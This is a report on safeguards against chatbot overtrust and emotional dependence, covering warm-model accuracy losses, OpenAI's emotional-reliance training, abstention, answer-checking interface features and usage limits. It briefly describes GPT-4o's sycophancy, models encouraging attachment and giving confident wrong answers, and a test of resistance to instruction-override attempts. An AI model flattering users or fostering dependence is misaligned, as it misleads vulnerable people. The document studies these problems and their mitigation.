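| The question and an expression of sadness | 11.9 |
| The question, a false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

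On medical questions the increase was 8.6 points. A warm model is therefore most likely to mislead users like a frightened father who writes that he thinks the dose is 10 ml. The company might not notice, because the warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of general knowledge and mathematics.

To test whether any retraining of this kind damages a model, Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style. The cold models' error rates ranged from 13 points lower than the originals' to 3 points higher, which suggests that the warmth caused the damage, although the warm and cold replies may have differed in other ways too.

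Cheng and colleagues varied the tone while holding the content fixed, and found that a warm tone did not change people's judgement. When Ibrahim and colleagues tried to change only the tone, the content changed too. A warm and accurate chatbot therefore seems possible, but a company can't assume that it has built one. It should repeat its accuracy tests whenever it changes the chatbot's personality, and include test cases with users who are sad or mistaken.

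The same results make a less warm model an unusually attractive safeguard, since it might reduce both harms. The evidence that it would do so is indirect, because Kirk and colleagues measured attachment without testing factual accuracy, and Ibrahim and colleagues did the reverse. Both studies also used models that are now old.

### OpenAI's training against emotional reliance

Companies have begun to train models directly to discourage dependence. On 3 October 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-5, then ChatGPT's default model, to encourage people who seemed too attached to it to value their other relationships. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of users show signs of heightened attachment in a given week, or 150,000 people for every 100 million users.

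| Test | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT conversations | GPT-5 in August 2025 | About 80% fewer replies that broke OpenAI's guidelines |
| More than 1,000 hard conversations, graded by software | GPT-5 in August 2025 | 97% of replies acceptable, up from 50% |
| Hard conversations, graded by clinicians | GPT-4o, an older model | 42% fewer undesirable replies |

The clinicians' figure is probably the most informative of the three, though it is the least impressive. The software applied OpenAI's own guidelines, which the company also used to train the model, so the 97% partly measures how well the model learned them. Clinicians could use their own judgement, although they agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time across OpenAI's mental health tests. None of the three results shows that anyone became less dependent, because OpenAI measured the model's replies and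 not their effect on people. Measuring that effect would take a trial like Kirk and colleagues'.

The update may have made the model slightly less accurate. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which reports the company's tests of the model, includes a test of about 4,000 short factual questions. The share of wrong answers rose from 49% to 52%, and the share of correct answers fell from 46% to 44%. With so many questions, the difference is probably not due to chance. The training against dependence may not be the cause, since the update also changed other behaviour, but anyone who sees only the emotional reliance figures would miss the drop in accuracy.

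Later models seem to have improved further. In August 2026 OpenAI began publishing separate results for users under 18. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports that the model did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on emotional reliance among teenagers and in all five other teenage categories. The largest gains were in eating disorders and in age-restricted goods and dangerous challenges. When OpenAI knows or predicts that a user is under 18, its training is meant to keep the model from engaging in romantic role-play or presenting itself as a substitute for real relationships. These tests use difficult cases and OpenAI's own standards, so they too can't show how often teenagers get bad replies or what happens to them afterwards.

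### Declining to answer

A developer can guard against overtrust by training a model to decline to answer when it is unsure, which researchers call abstention. This keeps some wrong answers from misleading users, however much they trust the model.

Many tests discourage models from leaving a question blank when they are unsure. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer or a blank earns nothing, a model gets its best score by always guessing. If a wrong answer instead loses c points, a model that is right with probability p gains p − (1 − p) × c on average by answering, so it should answer only when p is greater than c/(1 + c). With a penalty of one point, the model should be at least 50% sure before answering. For medicine doses, a penalty of nine points might be more suitable, and the model should then be at least 90% sure. The rule works only if the model can estimate roughly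 how likely it is to be right.

Leading models differ widely in how often they guess. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, takes the questions a model fails to answer correctly and measures the share to which it gave a wrong answer. The figures below come from its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) and *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026).

| Model | Guessed when it could not answer correctly |
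|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra, at maximum effort | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, at maximum effort | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, at high effort | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% |

The 59% doesn't mean that 59% of GPT-6.2 Astra's answers are wrong. The share of all questions that a model answers wrongly is

wrong answers = (1 − accuracy) × guess rate

If two models can each answer 700 of 1,000 questions correctly, one that guesses at 59% of the remaining 300 gives 177 wrong answers, and one that guesses at 4% gives 12. Training the first model to decline as often as the second would therefore remove as many errors as raising the share of questions it can answer from 70% to about 98% while it still guessed at 59% of the rest.

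The second model's drawback is that it declines 288 questions. Some of the users who asked them will give up, and others will turn to a source that may be worse, as the parents who searched a forum for doses did. The guess rate also doesn't measure needless caution, because a model that declined every question would score a perfect 0%. A buyer should look at the guess rate and the accuracy together.

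Abstention might not have helped the father with the syrup, because the chatbot was missing a detail about his bottle rather than a medical fact. It would have been safer to ask which strength he had before giving any number. A test of factual questions doesn't measure whether a chatbot asks for missing details, so a chatbot with a low guess rate may still not ask.

### More accurate models and less careful users

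Reducing a model's errors reduces the harm from overtrust, but part of the gain disappears if people also check its answers less. Suppose a chatbot's error rate falls from 10% to 5%, and its users respond by accepting 80% of its wrong answers instead of 50%. In every 1,000 answers, they used to accept 50 wrong ones (1,000 × 0.10 × 0.5) and now accept 40 (1,000 × 0.05 × 0.8). Accepted errors have fallen by only 20%, even though the chatbot makes half as many errors.

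This problem has a limit, because nobody can accept more than 100% of the errors they see. If people already accept half of them, halving the error rate can at worst leave the number of accepted errors unchanged. A much smaller rise in acceptance can cancel a small improvement, such as the earlier fall from 5% to 4% in wrong answers about doses. People may also use a better chatbot more often and for more serious questions, which the error rate doesn't capture.

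At least one experiment found that better AI made people's work worse. For *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), Fabrizio Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to assess job applications and randomly varied the quality of the AI recommendations they saw. Recruiters with the better AI put in less effort, followed its recommendations more automatically, and made less accurate assessments than recruiters with the worse AI. They were screening a fixed set of applications rather than having a conversation, so the result may not fully carry over to chatbots, but it shows that people's loss of attention can outweigh the AI's gain in accuracy.

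People can reasonably check a chatbot less when it makes fewer mistakes. If a wrong answer costs £200, a check that always catches it is worth £20 when 10% of answers are wrong and £10 when 5% are. If the check takes £15 worth of someone's time, it is worth doing at the 10% error rate but not at 5%. People overtrust a chatbot when they reduce their checking by more than its improvement justifies, or on questions where it hasn't improved.

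### The replacement of GPT-4o

The best-known substitution so far is OpenAI's replacement of GPT-4o, which many users loved, with GPT-5. In April 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that GPT-4o's personality had become too sycophantic (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, *Friend or Tool?*, 2025). In August it made GPT-5 the default in ChatGPT, describing it as less sycophantic and better at avoiding unhealthy emotional reliance. GPT-5 also had a noticeably more muted tone.

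Users objected at once. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025), a study of reactions in Japanese and English, includes a comment from a Japanese user who described the old model as a friend and reported crying all morning. Within 24 hours OpenAI had partly restored the model; *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports that the restoration was temporary and for paying users. In early 2026 OpenAI announced that it would permanently retire GPT-4o that February, and people again campaigned under the hashtag #keep4o to keep it.

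Dependence seems to explain only part of the campaign. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) analysed 1,482 of the posts and found signs of a relationship with the model in 402, or 27%. Other posts were about disrupted work, lost creativity or the right of paying customers to choose their tools. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* leans towards seeing the campaign as grief over a lost attachment rather than a reasoned judgement about what the new model could do, and finds support for this in earlier research. People who post under a protest hashtag aren't typical users, so the 27% doesn't show how many of ChatGPT's users were attached to GPT-4o. But the range of complaints does suggest that a company could have met many of them without keeping the personality that caused concern.

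The replacement had two weaknesses as a safeguard. The first was that the old model remained available for months to anyone willing to pay, just as the old syringes had remained available at the Texas hospital. The people who went back to the old model presumably included those most attached to it.

OpenAI also made the switch before it had a standard test for emotional reliance. It added one to its routine safety tests only in October, and when it ran that test on August's GPT-5, only about half of the replies to hard cases were acceptable. CDC recommends comparing the new risks with the old ones, and the test came late for that. OpenAI's clinicians later compared GPT-4o with the October version of GPT-5, not the one users received in August, and the newer model did better.

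A calmer replacement would have come with notice and an explanation, as any withdrawal should, and a date after which nobody could go back to the old model. It might also have kept what people valued for their work, such as GPT-4o's creativity, and changed only its flattery and displays of attachment. Training may not be able to separate these traits so cleanly, since warmth and sycophancy appeared together in Ibrahim and colleagues' models.

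### Which level trained behaviour belongs to

A trained behaviour is a tendency a model acquires in training, such as admitting uncertainty or discouraging dependence. It could be compared to a machine guard, because it works without any effort from the user, or to staff training, because the model usually, but not always, does what it learned.

There is good evidence for the first comparison. Participants in Kirk and colleagues' study took no precautions of their own, but the version of the model they were given affected how attached they became. OpenAI's October update applied even to people who had never heard of it. The newest models' behaviour is also hard for users to override. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-6 Astra kept following instructions from the company or from developers in 99.99% of attempts to make it ignore them.

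Even the updated GPT-5 failed about 2% of the hard emotional reliance cases. Unlike a guard on a saw, which stays there until somebody removes it, trained behaviour can also get worse when a company releases a new model, because the developer has to teach and test it afresh. Anthropic reported that its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models had got worse in some respects at responding to people who discussed suicide and self-harm. It largely dealt with the problem by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that a company gives a model before each conversation. The next version, Mythos 5.1, had mixed results on safety tests, and Anthropic again found that instructions in the system prompt helped.

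Instructions are a weaker tool than training. Kirk and colleagues chose steering over instructions partly because participants could have talked the chatbot out of following instructions. In an earlier version of their study, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) also instructed two models to be warm instead of training them, and the effects on accuracy were smaller and less consistent than with training. Instructions in Anthropic's own app also don't apply when people use the same model through another company's product.

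Training a model changes the product, whereas administrative controls such as staff training rely on people to behave differently. Its level in the hierarchy should therefore depend on what the user must still do after receiving the reply, just as a monitor belongs to the same level as the response it triggers.

| What the training changes | Example | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful replies become rarer | Less flattery; fewer wrong answers | Substitution, once the old model is gone |
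| The model withholds a doubtful reply | Declining to answer when unsure | Engineering control |
| The reply gives advice | Suggesting that the user check the label or call a friend | Administrative control |

By this rule, much of what developers call safer behaviour ranks lower than it first appears. A chatbot that tells a lonely user she deserves other people's company is giving her a reminder, and however well timed it is, she still has to call someone. A chatbot protects her without her help if it never hints that it would be hurt by her calling. Similarly, an answer that ends with "I may be wrong" leaves the father to check it, whereas if the chatbot refuses to guess, he has no guess to check.

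The failures affect how strong a safeguard is within its level. A trained model differs from trained staff because its flaws and their repairs are present in every copy, while one careless nurse endangers only her own patients.

The harm done when a trained behaviour fails also depends on where the failures occur, not only on their average rate. Suppose that 1% of a companion's replies encourage dependence. If these are spread evenly, someone who receives 100 replies a week will see about one a week, which probably does little harm. But if they all occur in very long conversations, which account for 2% of replies, then half of the replies in those conversations encourage dependence, and the people having them are likely to be the most dependent users.

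There are reasons to fear the second pattern. OpenAI says its safeguards can fall short in long conversations. In October 2025 it reported that its latest models stayed more than 95% reliable in long and difficult test conversations about suicide and self-harm. That is encouraging, but OpenAI gave no matching figure for emotional reliance. By August 2026 its tests also included mental health conversations in which a simulated user tries to draw out bad replies. Kirk and colleagues' month of daily chats can't show whether the second pattern occurs, because each chat lasted only 5 to 10 minutes and the steering stayed on throughout.

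Tests of this kind are most of the evidence anyone can have that trained behaviour is safe. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* contrasts this with aircraft, which are safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout their development, not because test planes haven't crashed. When OpenAI amended the GPT-6 Astra card in September 2026, it conceded that an absence of observed failures in its alignment tests "does not establish reliability across settings". A buyer who wants to rely on trained behaviour should therefore ask for the current version's failure rates by length of conversation, and ask again whenever the company replaces the model.

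## Interface features that make people check answers

Even a well-trained model gives some wrong answers, so a company may also design the interface to make users check what the model tells them. For example, the interface can hold back an answer until the user has thought about the question, or mark the words most likely to be wrong. These features are meant to reduce the share of wrong answers that users accept, and they don't change how often the model is wrong.

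Features that make people check a chatbot's answers are meant to reduce how many wrong answers they accept, but may also lead them to reject more right ones. A trial has to measure both changes and the effect on overall accuracy, which depends on both and on how often the chatbot is right.

### Thinking before seeing the answer

Researchers call a feature "cognitive forcing" if it interrupts people as they make a decision and pushes them to think it through. The idea began in medicine, with checklists and pauses before a diagnosis. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), published before ChatGPT existed, Buçinca and colleagues tested three such features with AI advice.

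- The user answers alone, then sees the AI's suggestion with its reasons and can change the answer. If the two disagree, the user has a motive to read the reasons.
- The user waits 30 seconds for the suggestion and may form a view in the meantime.
- The suggestion stays hidden until the user clicks a button to see it.

The 199 participants looked at photos of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement for it. The simulated AI picked the wrong ingredient in a quarter of the questions.

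When the AI was wrong, people who saw its suggestion from the start chose the same wrong ingredient 64% of the time. Cognitive forcing reduced this to 48%, and its three versions did not differ significantly. Correct answers on these questions rose from 8% to 27%. People with no AI got 49% right, so forcing recovered less than half of the accuracy lost to the AI's wrong suggestions.

Across all questions, accuracy barely changed (56% without forcing and 57% with it). These averages imply that when the AI was right, people's accuracy fell from about 72% to 67%, which cancelled most of the gain from when it was wrong.

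Other studies suggest that it helps people to answer before seeing the AI's answer. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, describe an experiment by Green and Chen on predicting whether defendants would miss court or be arrested again. People were most accurate when they gave a judgement both before and after seeing an algorithm's. Agudo and colleagues found in their own experiments on deciding guilt that a wrong AI assessment harmed people's judgements more when they saw it before judging. This result follows partly from the experiments' design, since people can't be misled by an assessment they haven't seen yet.

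But forcing doesn't always work. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people in which three kinds of forcing failed to reduce bias from AI advice about whether psychiatric patients would become violent.

Timing may explain some of the differences. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) tested a forced pause that appeared only when a user's trust in the AI was high. The pause reduced poor decisions about when to follow the AI and made final answers more accurate. A 10-second "AI is thinking" message for users with low trust didn't make them more willing to take good advice. A pause therefore seems most useful for people about to accept an answer without thinking, though a chatbot would need a way to recognise them.

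### Highlighting doubtful words

A language model writes one word fragment at a time and assigns each a probability. Software can colour the words whose probability was low, so that readers know where to look for mistakes. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) reports a trial in which words appeared in red if their probability was below about 37% and in pink if it was between about 37% and 61%.

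These probabilities measure how predictable the wording was, not whether the claim is true. A model can assign similar probabilities to "about" and "roughly" while assigning a high probability to a wrong dose.

Bo and colleagues recruited 400 US adults, who answered two hard logic questions from a law school admission test and estimated the number of beans in two jars. Everyone answered alone first, then saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again. On the logic questions, the advice was right half the time. One group got plain advice, and another got advice with doubtful words highlighted. A third group got advice that argued for an answer without stating it, so they had to work out which answer it supported. The table covers logic questions on which the advice differed from the person's first answer.

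| Form of the advice | Wrong advice accepted | Right advice rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 56% | 34% |
| Doubtful words highlighted | 38% | 48% |
| Answer implied but not stated | 37% | 42% |

Both features significantly reduced the share of wrong advice that people accepted. They also seem to have made people reject more right advice, although those increases could be due to chance. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. (A fourth group, whose advice came with a general disclaimer, did better on the logic questions but not on the jars.)

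A later trial, reported in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026), was more discouraging. Its participants, 192 US graduates, were given eight hard medical questions with answers from GPT-4o mini, half of them wrong. They could open links or search the web before deciding. Some saw one uncertainty score for the whole answer, others a score for each step of the reasoning, and others highlighting on individual words.

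| Uncertainty shown for | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 52% | 17% | 66% |
| The whole answer | 55% | 23% | 62% |
| Each reasoning step | 52% | 18% | 65% |
| Individual words | 57% | 11% | 65% |

None of the displays improved accuracy. Highlighting words made people agree with the chatbot more often overall (73% instead of 67%), perhaps because the unmarked words looked safe. Scores for each reasoning step reduced checking. People opened links for 32% of the questions, compared with 56% when they saw no uncertainty information, and searched the web for 25% instead of 34%. They seem to have treated the scores as a substitute for looking things up. That would be reasonable if the scores were reliable, but Villavicencio and colleagues note that models are often overconfident about wrong answers.

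### Why more caution may not mean better judgement

A feature can improve people's judgement only if it helps them tell wrong answers from right ones. A 30-second wait gives the father time to think, but it won't help him spot a wrong answer if he doesn't know that the syrup comes in two strengths. He may become more hesitant, but equally so about right and wrong answers. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), a research review, treats Bo and colleagues' trial as the most direct evidence that this happens.

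For a question with two possible answers, the effect of a feature on accuracy is

change in accuracy = (1 − p) × w − p × r

where p is the share of the chatbot's answers that are right, w is the fall in the share of wrong answers accepted, and r is the rise in the share of right answers rejected. In Bo and colleagues' trial, highlighting gave a w of 18 percentage points and an r of 14. If half of a chatbot's answers are right, the formula gives a gain of 2 points. If 90% are right, it gives a loss of about 11 points. The law school questions had five options, so rejecting a wrong answer often led to another wrong one, and the real effect would be worse.

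Trials in which half of the answers are wrong make features that prompt checking look more useful than they would be in a good chatbot. If 90% of a chatbot's answers are right, rejecting an extra 1% of the right answers cancels the benefit of rejecting an extra 9% of the wrong ones.

Accepting a wrong dose is much worse than rejecting a right one, so accuracy alone can't show whether highlighting is worthwhile. Suppose parents ask 1,000 questions about doses and the chatbot gets 50 of them wrong, as in the earlier example. If highlighting had the same effect on them, they would accept 9 fewer wrong doses and reject 133 more right ones. If each wrong dose accepted costs £200, that saves £1,800, so highlighting is worthwhile if each needless rejection costs less than about £13.50. A parent who rejects a right dose may lose only a few minutes on the phone to a pharmacist. Highlighting would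 just be a nuisance for restaurant recommendations, where a wrong answer does little harm.

### Explanations, sources and contradictions

An explanation lets the user follow the reasoning behind an answer, and a source lets them compare the answer with a page the chatbot didn't write. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested both in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. They asked 308 US adults eight hard factual questions, each with two possible answers, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Half of the chatbot's answers were wrong. The last column of the table shows the results recalculated for a chatbot that is right 90% of the time, assuming people would respond to right answers and to wrong answers as they did in the trial.

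| Shown with the answer | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | Accuracy in the trial | Accuracy if 90% of answers are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 78% | 33% | 45% | 63% |
| Explanation | 83% | 22% | 48% | 72% |
| Sources | 68% | 27% | 53% | 69% |
| Explanation and sources | 77% | 20% | 52% | 74% |

Explanations made people more willing to accept any answer, right or wrong. Sources led people to accept fewer wrong answers and more right ones. Adding an explanation to the sources removed most of the protection against wrong answers. Even so, by this calculation the combination gives the best overall accuracy once a chatbot is right more than about 57% of the time. Sources alone are better where accepting a wrong answer does much more harm than rejecting a right one.

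Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a source, and only 45 opened one for every question that had them. When the chatbot was wrong, people who opened a source still got the right answer only 37% of the time, compared with 24% for people who were offered sources but didn't open any. The links all worked and mostly led to accurate pages, so people using a chatbot with worse sources would probably do less well.

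Just seeing sources also seems to reassure people. When the chatbot was wrong and gave no explanation, adding sources raised people's confidence in their final answers from 4.9 to 5.4 on a seven-point scale. *VArify* (2026) cites a similar finding that specialists could overtrust wrong answers that came with helpful-looking diagrams.

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out that Kim and colleagues' sources came with no explanation of how they supported the answer. It describes an alternative, proposed by Miller, in which a system gives the evidence for and against each option instead of recommending one. A chatbot could show the father the dose for each strength of syrup side by side. He would then have to find out which strength he had, even if he hadn't known there were two.

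Contradictions are another sign that an answer may be wrong. An interface can look for them within one answer, or generate several answers to the same question and show where they disagree. In Kim and colleagues' trial, 3 of the 12 explanations for wrong answers happened to contradict themselves. One said that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People accepted 70% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations and 83% of those with consistent ones.

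The researchers didn't assign the contradictions at random, and none of the right answers contained one, so the trial can't show how many right answers people would reject because of them. Comparing several answers also wouldn't help when a model makes the same mistake every time. Still, people accepted 70% of the wrong answers even when the explanation contained the evidence against them. Kim and colleagues suggest highlighting the two clashing statements, which might help because it would point to a specific problem instead of a general doubt.

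### Questions about a plan or draft

Research on overreliance has mostly used questions with one right answer, as *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) notes, but many people ask chatbots to draft documents. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues had 214 people review an AI's plan and draft for each of five writing tasks. Three of the plans contained a deliberate error, which carried over into the draft.

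Before giving their final verdict, some participants had to identify the assumptions behind steps in the plan. Others had to consider what would happen if a key step changed, and a third group did both. The control group answered no such questions.

People who identified assumptions accepted faulty work least often, and those who considered a changed step accepted it most often. These two groups differed significantly from each other, but neither differed significantly from the control group. No two groups differed significantly in how often they rejected sound work.

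A second analysis, which adjusted for differences between people and tasks, seems to contradict the first, because it ranks the four groups for accuracy in the opposite order. In this analysis, identifying assumptions cut the odds of accurate feedback by more than half compared with the control group (odds ratio 0.45). One of the two analyses may have its scale reversed, in which case the questions may have helped a good deal. As published, the trial isn't good evidence for or against the questions.

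Questions about the answer itself may be more promising. *Is That Clear?* (2026) cites research in which people got better at spotting flawed claims when questions prompted them to reason about a chatbot's answers.

### Blocking an action until someone has checked

Software can also refuse to carry out an action until somebody has recorded a check. In a hospital, this might work as follows.

1. The chatbot proposes a dose and states which strength of syrup it has assumed.
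2. The medicine cabinet stays locked while a nurse scans the bottle's label.
3. The software compares the two strengths and unlocks the cabinet only if they match.
4. It saves a record of the scan.

A cheaper version replaces the scan with a checkbox labelled "I have checked the strength". This also blocks the action until someone ticks the box, but a tick doesn't prove that they checked the strength.

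Prisons in Catalonia use a system called RisCanvi to predict whether inmates will reoffend. Officials have to confirm or modify each assessment, but they disagree with RisCanvi only 3.2% of the time, according to figures that Agudo and colleagues cite. Only 18% of the inmates it rates as high-risk go on to reoffend, and the system doesn't show officials this figure.

A low rate of disagreement doesn't prove that officials approve everything without thinking, because a very accurate system would need few changes. But it does limit how much good the step can be doing:

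share of errors caught ≤ share of outputs changed ÷ share of outputs wrong

If 10% of a system's outputs are wrong and reviewers change 3.2% of all outputs, they catch at most 32% of the errors. An organisation can calculate this limit from its own records if it has a separate estimate of the error rate.

Adding a second reviewer may not help much. *Check the box!*, a study of AI in hiring, cites a flight simulation in which crews were as prone to follow faulty automation as people working alone. In another simulation, people did better when researchers made them responsible for overall performance. A recorded check may therefore work better if it includes the name of someone who will have to explain any mistake.

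### What users dislike and how they avoid it

People tend to dislike the features that protect them from overreliance. Participants in Buçinca and colleagues' study found cognitive forcing more complex than seeing the AI's suggestion straight away. When the AI was wrong, they did best with the designs they liked and trusted least. In Bo and colleagues' trial, users rated highlighted and implied advice as less helpful than plain advice. A company that chooses features by customer satisfaction would probably reject the ones that reduce overreliance most.

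Others avoid the effort. When the implied advice in the jar task left out the final calculation, the share of people who moved towards advice that would have helped them fell from 91% to 67%, possibly because some kept their own guess rather than do the sum.

People who already enjoy mental effort may also benefit most from cognitive forcing. Buçinca and colleagues divided participants by how much they enjoy it. Both groups got better at identifying the ingredient when the AI was wrong, but only the group that enjoys effort more got significantly better at the whole task, which included choosing the best replacement.

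The trials also leave out many of the least attentive people. Buçinca and colleagues excluded 49 of their 260 recruits for repeatedly choosing ingredients that weren't on the plate. Villavicencio and colleagues excluded 83 of 275 for failing screening or attention checks. This is normal practice and reduces noise in the results, but people who click through an experiment without reading probably use chatbots the same way.

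The trials also don't show whether the effects last. Those that reported session lengths took about 10 minutes to an hour, and none followed people into a second session. A forced question may work well at first, but after weeks of use people may answer it without thinking. Doctors already have this problem with computer alerts. *Who Does What?* cites research in which cognitive forcing made people more inclined to follow automated advice. The best test would be to give the same people a feature for several months, plant occasional errors and see whether they still catch them.

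### Which level each feature belongs to

A feature is best classed as an engineering control if it still protects users who do everything as carelessly as the interface allows. A step that users can't skip may not meet this test, because people can carry out many compulsory steps without thinking.

| Feature | What a careless user can do | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Highlighted words or contradictions | Ignore them | Administrative |
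| Optional sources | Leave them unopened | Administrative |
| Compulsory wait | Look at something else | Administrative |
| Box to confirm a check | Tick it without checking | Administrative |
| Own answer required first | Type anything | Weak engineering |
| Label scan compared by software | Scan the bottle, but not get past a mismatch | Engineering |

A highlight, like a warning, protects only users who notice it and act on it. Reading sources is like wearing protective equipment, because users have to choose to do it. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) points out that users still have to decide which answers to check, even when they have the tools to check them. Workplace controls are also less dependable when workers have to decide to use them.

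Requiring users to give their own answer first ranks slightly higher, because the chatbot's answer stays hidden by default and takes some effort to reveal. But users can still accept that answer once it appears. The label scan is a full engineering control because the software makes the comparison, and the cabinet stays locked if the nurse forgets to scan the bottle.

Trial results can still justify departing from this ranking. Showing sources ranks low, but it improved accuracy more in Kim and colleagues' trial than cognitive forcing did in Buçinca and colleagues' trial.

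### Does forced checking just rely on people again?

Most of these features arguably only move the burden of catching errors back to the user. A forced check depends on what the user knows, so someone who doesn't know the right dose of a medicine can't tell when the chatbot has got it wrong.

Expertise only partly protects people from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. With a wrong suggestion, the accuracy of very experienced radiologists fell from 82.3% to 45.5%, and that of inexperienced ones from 79.7% to 19.8%.

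The objection holds for features that only ask people to think harder, but it is weaker when a feature makes checking an answer easier than working it out. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking them took less effort than solving the task alone. A parent who would struggle to work out a dose can still read a number off a label. A link to the exact line in a dosing table should therefore work better than a link to a 40-page leaflet.

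Forced checks must also be rare enough that people take them seriously, which is another reason to use them only for the kinds of questions that produce most of a chatbot's errors.

When users have neither the knowledge nor an easy way to check an answer, forcing them to try mostly shifts the blame onto them. It would be better for the chatbot to decline, or for the company to take the answer from a reliable database. The father's case is easier because the missing fact is printed on his bottle. Requiring a photo of the label would protect him even if he didn't know that the syrup comes in two strengths.

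## Limits on use and automatic intervention in companion chats

Someone who depends on a companion chatbot may want what a safeguard takes away. Built-in safeguards against emotional overreliance therefore have to keep working even when users resent them, and they also restrict people whose chats were doing no harm.

A company can limit how long people chat, what the chatbot remembers or what character it plays. It can also run software that checks for signs of dependence and intervenes when it finds them.

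### Is time the right thing to limit?

Time spent with a chatbot is easy to measure, and heavy users tend to be worse off. The best-known evidence is a four-week trial by MIT and OpenAI, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). The researchers asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice. But they let participants decide how much time to spend, which averaged 5.3 minutes a day.

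People who spent more time with the chatbot ended the month lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it, and they socialised less. These are correlations. The analysis adjusted for how people felt at the start, but someone whose relationship broke up in the second week might have become lonelier and talked to ChatGPT more as a result. In that case, a cap on use would take away a source of comfort without relieving the loneliness. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether using one made people more or less lonely overall.

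The trial also did not cover the amounts of use that a cap would restrict. Its heaviest user averaged under 28 minutes a day, so a two-hour limit would have made almost no difference to anyone in the trial.

A more recent trial did vary access at random. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid 625 ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or a single day. Software blocked more than thirty assistants, so people couldn't easily switch to a rival. Loneliness fell more in the two-week group, by about a tenth of a standard deviation, and people in that group saw others in person more often. The difference in loneliness persisted two weeks after the break among the 442 people who answered a follow-up survey. The benefit was larger for people who had held their accounts longer, but not for those who had used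 AI more each day.

This is good evidence that restricting access can help some people a little. But 84% of the participants used ChatGPT mostly for productivity, and only 3.2% of their conversations were about relationships or personal reflection. They had also agreed to stop. Some of them turned to friends and colleagues for help they would normally have sought from AI. Someone with a two-hour daily allowance would have less need to do that.

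The evidence on companion users is weaker. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users, and 439 of them again about a year later. Those who had used chatbots more intensively, or more for companionship, tended to keep doing so, and sustained use was associated with slightly lower well-being. Less time with other people in person accounted for most of this association. However, the second survey measured chatbot use and in-person contact at the same time, so people may instead have turned to chatbots because they had few chances to see others.

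A daily cap also misses people who use a companion often but briefly. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026), a study of young adults, suggests that frequency of use and changes in use over time may be better signs of dependence than session length. Under a two-hour cap, a student who opens her companion 40 times a day for two minutes each time would never reach the limit, because her total is only 80 minutes. Someone who spends three hours on a role-play story every Sunday would reach it every week.

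Regular use doesn't make everyone dependent. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) assigned people to daily sessions with either a companion chatbot or word games. Four weeks after the study, 22% of the chatbot group said they had continued at all, compared with 62% of the word-game group. These people hadn't sought out a companion, so the result may not apply to those who do.

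Limiting time makes more sense when the harm is lost sleep, but an overnight lock would work better than a daily limit, because a user could still use the day's allowance at three in the morning.

### China's limits on video games

China has imposed hard time limits on video games, on a much larger scale than any chatbot company has tried. From November 2019, game companies had to limit under-18s to 1.5 hours of play a day, or three on public holidays, and block them from playing between 10 p.m. and 8 a.m.

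Zendle, Flick and colleagues (2023), in *No evidence that Chinese playtime mandates reduced heavy gaming*, analysed seven billion hours of play from the 11 weeks before the rule and the 11 weeks after. They counted an account as a heavy player if it played for more than four hours a day on six days of the week. The share of heavy players rose from 0.77% to 0.88%. The rule probably didn't cause this rise, since several other countries saw larger ones over the same weeks, but there was no sign of the fall the government wanted.

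The result is weaker evidence against time limits than it looks, because the data don't include players' ages. Tencent, a large Chinese games company, reported that minors accounted for only 6.4% of playtime on its games in September 2020. If minors made up the same share of heavy players in this study, and the rule had stopped them all, the overall figure would have fallen only from 0.77% to 0.72%. Ordinary changes in how much adults play could easily hide a drop that small. Zendle and colleagues acknowledge the problem, but still think an ineffective policy is the most likely explanation. Their data also came mostly from small developers' games, which minors may have moved to when the big companies enforced the rule.

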